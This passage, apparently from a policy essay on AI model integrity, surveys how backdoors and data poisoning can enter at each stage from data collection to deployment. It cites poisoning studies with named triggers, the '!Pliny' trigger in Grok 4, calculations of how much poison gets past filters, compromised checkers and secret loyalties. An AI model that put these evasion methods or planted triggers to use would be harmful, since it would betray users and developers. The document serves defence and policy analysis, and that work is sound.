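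Someone who swaps the finished weights faces only the final tests and succeeds 60% of the time. A filter ten times as good would cut the success rate of an attacker who has to get past it to 0.3%, but it wouldn't affect the 60% rate for swapped weights. This is a strong reason to protect every stage. Whether that would be enough depends on how well each control works.

### From data collection to deployment

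The table lists the main entry points and the controls that match them, drawn mostly from Banerjee and Aarne.

| Stage | How tampering can enter | Matching control |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Poisoned web pages, public code or purchased datasets | Filters, a record of each source and date, closer checks on suppliers |
| Pre-training | Changes to the stored data, the filters or the training code | Storage that nobody can overwrite, approval by several people for each change |
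| Post-training | An insider's examples, or data from a compromised model | The same controls on private data, plus tests at every checkpoint |
| Storage | Edited or swapped weights | Signed hashes and regular checks against them |
| Distribution | A compromised account or an altered copy | Signatures, comparison with the declared base model |
| Deployment | An unapproved model or altered standing instructions | Approval by several people, hash checks on the running model |

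Most of these controls come from ordinary computer security, but the data filters need protection of their own. An attacker who learns how a filter works can write poisoned data that passes it, and one who can alter the filter can make it let poisoned data through. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing knowledge of the filters among several teams and planting known bad samples to check that the filters still catch them.

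Records of origin matter most for data generated by other models. In an experiment described by Banerjee, Anthropic researchers prompted a model to prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on the numbers also came to prefer owls, although nothing in them referred to owls. The effect appeared only when both models came from the same base model. Filtering the numbers by their content would not catch this, but investigators could use a record of which model generated them to decide where to look.

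At deployment, more than the weights can change. Most products give the model standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's first message. If someone slipped "Alder Street release" into the coding assistant's system prompt, the backdoor would be active for every customer. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) also lists shared prompt templates and software packages as entry points, since one compromised template can pass hidden instructions to every agent that uses it.

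Companies can also restrict what a deployed model may do, isolate it from other systems and monitor its actions. These measures limit the harm from a backdoor that every earlier control missed, but they provide little evidence that the model has no backdoor.

### How much poison is enough

Data collection is the hardest stage to secure, because developers take much of their text from the open web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. The trigger was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and the harmless payload made the model write gibberish. The number of documents needed stayed about the same for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

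Banerjee and Aarne use this result to work out how accurate a filter would have to be. At an average of 1,150 tokens each, 250 documents contain about 287,000 tokens. They imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter, which makes 100 trillion tokens in all. If a filter catches a share c of the poison, the attacker has to supply

> 287,000 / (1 − c)

tokens for enough of them to get through.

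| Share of poison caught | Documents needed | Tokens needed | Share of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 287,000 | 0.00000029% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 29 million | 0.000029% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 287 million | 0.00029% |
| 99.99% | 2.5 million | 2.9 billion | 0.0029% |

Even if a filter caught 99.9% of the poison, an attacker would need it to make up only about one token in 350,000. A well-funded attacker can publish on that scale. Banerjee mentions the Pravda network, roughly 150 Russian websites that have published millions of articles optimised for AI companies' web crawlers. He has found no good evidence that this material reached training data and changed how models behave. In one preliminary study, only 5% of chatbot answers repeated the network's disinformation, and the researchers attributed those answers mostly to a lack of reliable coverage of the topics.

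The filter arithmetic is a large extrapolation, because the imagined model is almost 400 times as large as the largest one that Souly and colleagues tested. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would still be enough, and a payload more complicated than gibberish might also need more examples. The formula also assumes that the filter catches each document independently. A filter that detects one document with the "SUDO" trigger may well detect all of them, in which case supplying a thousand times as many wouldn't help the attacker.

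An attacker could also do better than the formula suggests. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned samples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. In other research, models acquired backdoors from data that contained neither the trigger nor the payload. Rerunning the training data through the finished model, as Banerjee suggests, might not expose such a backdoor.

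The calculation leaves out false alarms, which make accurate filtering wasteful. If the filter also removed 1% of clean text, it would discard a trillion clean tokens along with 287 million poisoned ones. About one in 3,500 discarded tokens would be poisoned.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

Most of the evidence on tampering comes from researchers who attacked their own models. Microsoft published two such studies in November 2026. The first is the study of edited weights, and Pogorelec reports that Microsoft had not seen real attackers use the technique. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) followed two days later and describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Together the two studies show that attacks during post-training, storage and distribution are possible, but not how often they happen.

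The best-known report of a real attack is weaker evidence than it appears. Banerjee and Aarne cite the DeepSeek R1 case as evidence that integrity attacks are already happening. Their source is *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), co-written by Pliny, who is credited with the attack. The dates also don't quite fit. Banerjee and Aarne place the attack in 2025, but DeepSeek released R1 in January of that year, so any text in its training data was almost certainly online before 2025. In his earlier essay, Banerjee wrote that he knew of no evidence that Pliny had been secretly poisoning public repositories.

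A similar claim from the same period suggests another explanation. Pliny announced a way around the safety rules of Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* quotes Pliny as saying that the attack used the model's search tool to bring in text that Pliny had put online months earlier. A model that reads planted text while answering a question hasn't learned it in training, so its weights may be clean. The same could be true of R1, so the R1 backdoor remains an unconfirmed claim by its supposed author until someone reproduces the behaviour with web search switched off or finds the text in DeepSeek's training data.

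The Grok 4 case is more convincing. According to Banerjee, xAI trained the model on posts from X that were full of Pliny's published tricks for getting around safety rules, and afterwards typing "!Pliny" was enough to remove the model's safeguards. Nobody intended this, so it belongs with the "natural backdoors" of Tao and colleagues. It still shows that public text can tie a trigger to a payload in a commercial model, which the R1 story does not prove.

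Attackers have compromised the ordinary software that AI developers depend on. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes a worm called Miasma that began spreading on 1 June 2026. In its first wave, the attackers hijacked publishing credentials and released malicious versions of 32 software packages. The packages carried signatures from SLSA, a scheme meant to show that software comes from a trustworthy build process. The account mentions no poisoned AI model in that wave, but a developer who relied on the signatures alone would have installed the malicious code.

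### What a buyer of open weights can do

The lifecycle argument is of limited use to a company that downloads a finished model, because it can't observe training that has already happened. The company may not even know where the model came from. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports research by the technology company Cisco showing that a country-of-origin label can obscure which earlier models a product builds on and what behaviour it inherited from them.

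The buyer can still control the later stages. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft advises companies to compare each saved copy of a model with the base it supposedly came from, before they deploy it and whenever it changes. The comparison can help expose tampering because implanted edits tend to be large changes in a few places, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights broadly. Advanced AI agents can also spot suspicious edits, but reliable detection requires the original weights. Comparing a model with its base would not reveal a backdoor already in the base.

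For the earlier stages, the buyer depends on what the developer recorded and is willing to share. A few models, such as OPEN-1B, come with enough published evidence for outsiders to check the training. Large customers could demand similar records in their contracts. A buyer who gets neither published evidence nor contractual records can rely only on imperfect tests of the finished model, and so should give it little access to important systems.

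### When the developer is the attacker

A dishonest developer can bypass the controls it runs on itself. An executive who wants a secretly loyal model may be able to approve the change, edit the log and choose which data the auditors see.

Banerjee and Aarne cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud as one precedent for misconduct at the top of a company. The fraud closely resembles a backdoor, because software in the company's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they ran. The company's own records would have done little to protect the public. Outside researchers uncovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road.

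This objection weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it. Controls become harder to evade when the power to change a model is split among people who don't answer to the same executive, or when an outsider holds the records. For example, if a developer deposits a hash of its data with an independent body before training, it can't swap in another dataset later without being detected, though it could still have poisoned the data before making the hash. To guard against a dishonest developer, outsiders therefore need access to the data as well as proof that the developer used it. Testing by outsiders also becomes more important, because it is the only evidence that the developer doesn't produce.

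Buying from several developers also offers some protection. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that government employees could have models from different companies check each other's work. A single dishonest developer would then have to get its model's output past a competitor's model.

### Who checks the checking tools

Any control relies on tools that someone could also compromise. Ken Thompson gave the classic example in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). A compiler turns readable source code into a program that a computer can run. Thompson described a compiler that added a backdoor whenever it compiled the login program, and added this same behaviour whenever it compiled a new version of itself. The source code of the compiler and the login program could then be clean, and a programmer who read every line would not find the backdoor.

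AI development has similar loops. Developers use trained models to filter data, judge test results, generate training examples and write code. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass a secret loyalty to its successors through the data it generates. If a developer uses last year's model to filter the training data for this year's model and to test the result, the developer is assuming that last year's model was clean. Checking last year's model with its predecessor requires the same assumption about the predecessor.

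Programmers can partly answer Thompson with a method that David Wheeler developed in the 2000s. They compile the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, use the result to compile the source code again, and compare the final program with the suspect compiler. If the two match exactly, an attacker could have escaped detection only by compromising both compilers in compatible ways. The comparison works only if compiling the same code always gives the same result, which is one more reason to make training exactly repeatable.

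Developers can apply the same idea by using filters and judges from different sources. If each of two checkers had an independent 5% chance of being compromised, there would be a 0.25% chance that both were. Real AI tools are less independent, because many models learn from much the same web text or descend from the same base model, so one attack might affect both checkers. Using different sources makes an attack harder, but developers always have to trust some people and hardware.

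### What the controls cost

Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of their controls impose "significant productivity taxes", which discourage companies from adopting them. Requiring several people to approve each change to a dataset slows down researchers who make many changes a day. Dividing knowledge of the data filters among teams can produce worse filters and concentrates power in the few people who know the whole system. Exactly repeatable training can take several times as long as ordinary training.

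Signing checkpoints, recording where data came from and requiring a second approval before release are reasonable first steps, because they take little effort and block some of the easiest ways to insert a backdoor. Saving every training step or repeating the whole run takes far more resources and may never be practical for the largest models.

A harder problem is that the benefits are mostly unmeasured. Researchers have published detection rates for scanners and audits, but there appear to be no comparable figures for how often a developer's controls stop a determined attempt to poison a frontier model. Banerjee and Aarne propose government-led exercises that could provide such figures. Intelligence agencies would try to break into developers' systems, and specialist companies would separately try to subvert models on isolated test equipment. The companies would begin with full access and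 knowledge of the defences, then lose these advantages round by round. The results would show how much protection a developer needs before its defenders reliably catch the attack.

### Whether defenders have the advantage

Defenders have some advantages over attackers. An outsider who poisons web pages can't tell whether the text will survive filtering, and later training may erase its effect. A developer has the data, the earlier checkpoints and the logs, and can re-examine them whenever someone invents a better test.

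Attackers also face a trade-off between reach and secrecy. Banerjee thinks testers might well discover a backdoor that activates in all American code before release. One that activates only on an obscure phrase is easier to hide but affects only projects that contain the phrase. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* stresses that secret loyalties have a weak point because they must serve someone in particular.

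These advantages are much weaker against insiders than against outsiders, because insiders can study the filters and may control the logs. The trade-off between reach and secrecy also matters less to an attacker with a single target. Someone who can already add text to one company's code could insert "Alder Street release" there and nowhere else. Most of the defender's advantages also exist only if the developer has already kept its filters secret and its records intact, so the optimistic view supports lifecycle control.

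### Guidance and commitments

Early voluntary commitments dealt mainly with theft. The commitments that leading AI companies made at the White House in 2023 and those announced at the Seoul summit in 2024 both included investment in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards to protect unreleased model weights. These safeguards also make it harder to swap the weights, but they don't protect against poisoned web data.

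*Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which British, American and other cybersecurity agencies published in 2023, covers design, development, deployment and operation, and recommends hashes or signatures for model files and datasets. *AI Data Security*, which American agencies and their partners published in 2025, addresses poisoned data directly and recommends tracking where data came from. Both documents are voluntary. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have measures against poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components where appropriate, but a general coding assistant would not normally count as high-risk.

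Banerjee and Aarne say that integrity has no equivalent of *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND that sets out security levels against theft. This is fair as far as levels are concerned, although the guidance from 2023 and 2025 does contain some concrete advice on integrity. They want the US standards institute NIST to add integrity to a voluntary standard with three levels, each matched to a stronger attacker:

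| Proposed level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Criminal groups and insiders | 10 people, up to $1 million |
| 2 | Standard operations by capable intelligence agencies | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
| 3 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people for several years, up to $1 billion |

They expect the second and third levels to need further research before developers can implement them. They also want a centre where AI developers and security agencies can share information about attacks. The White House's AI Action Plan already calls for such a centre, but for critical industries that use AI rather than for the companies that build the models. Existing antitrust protections for sharing security information may also not cover developers who warn each other about poisoned data.
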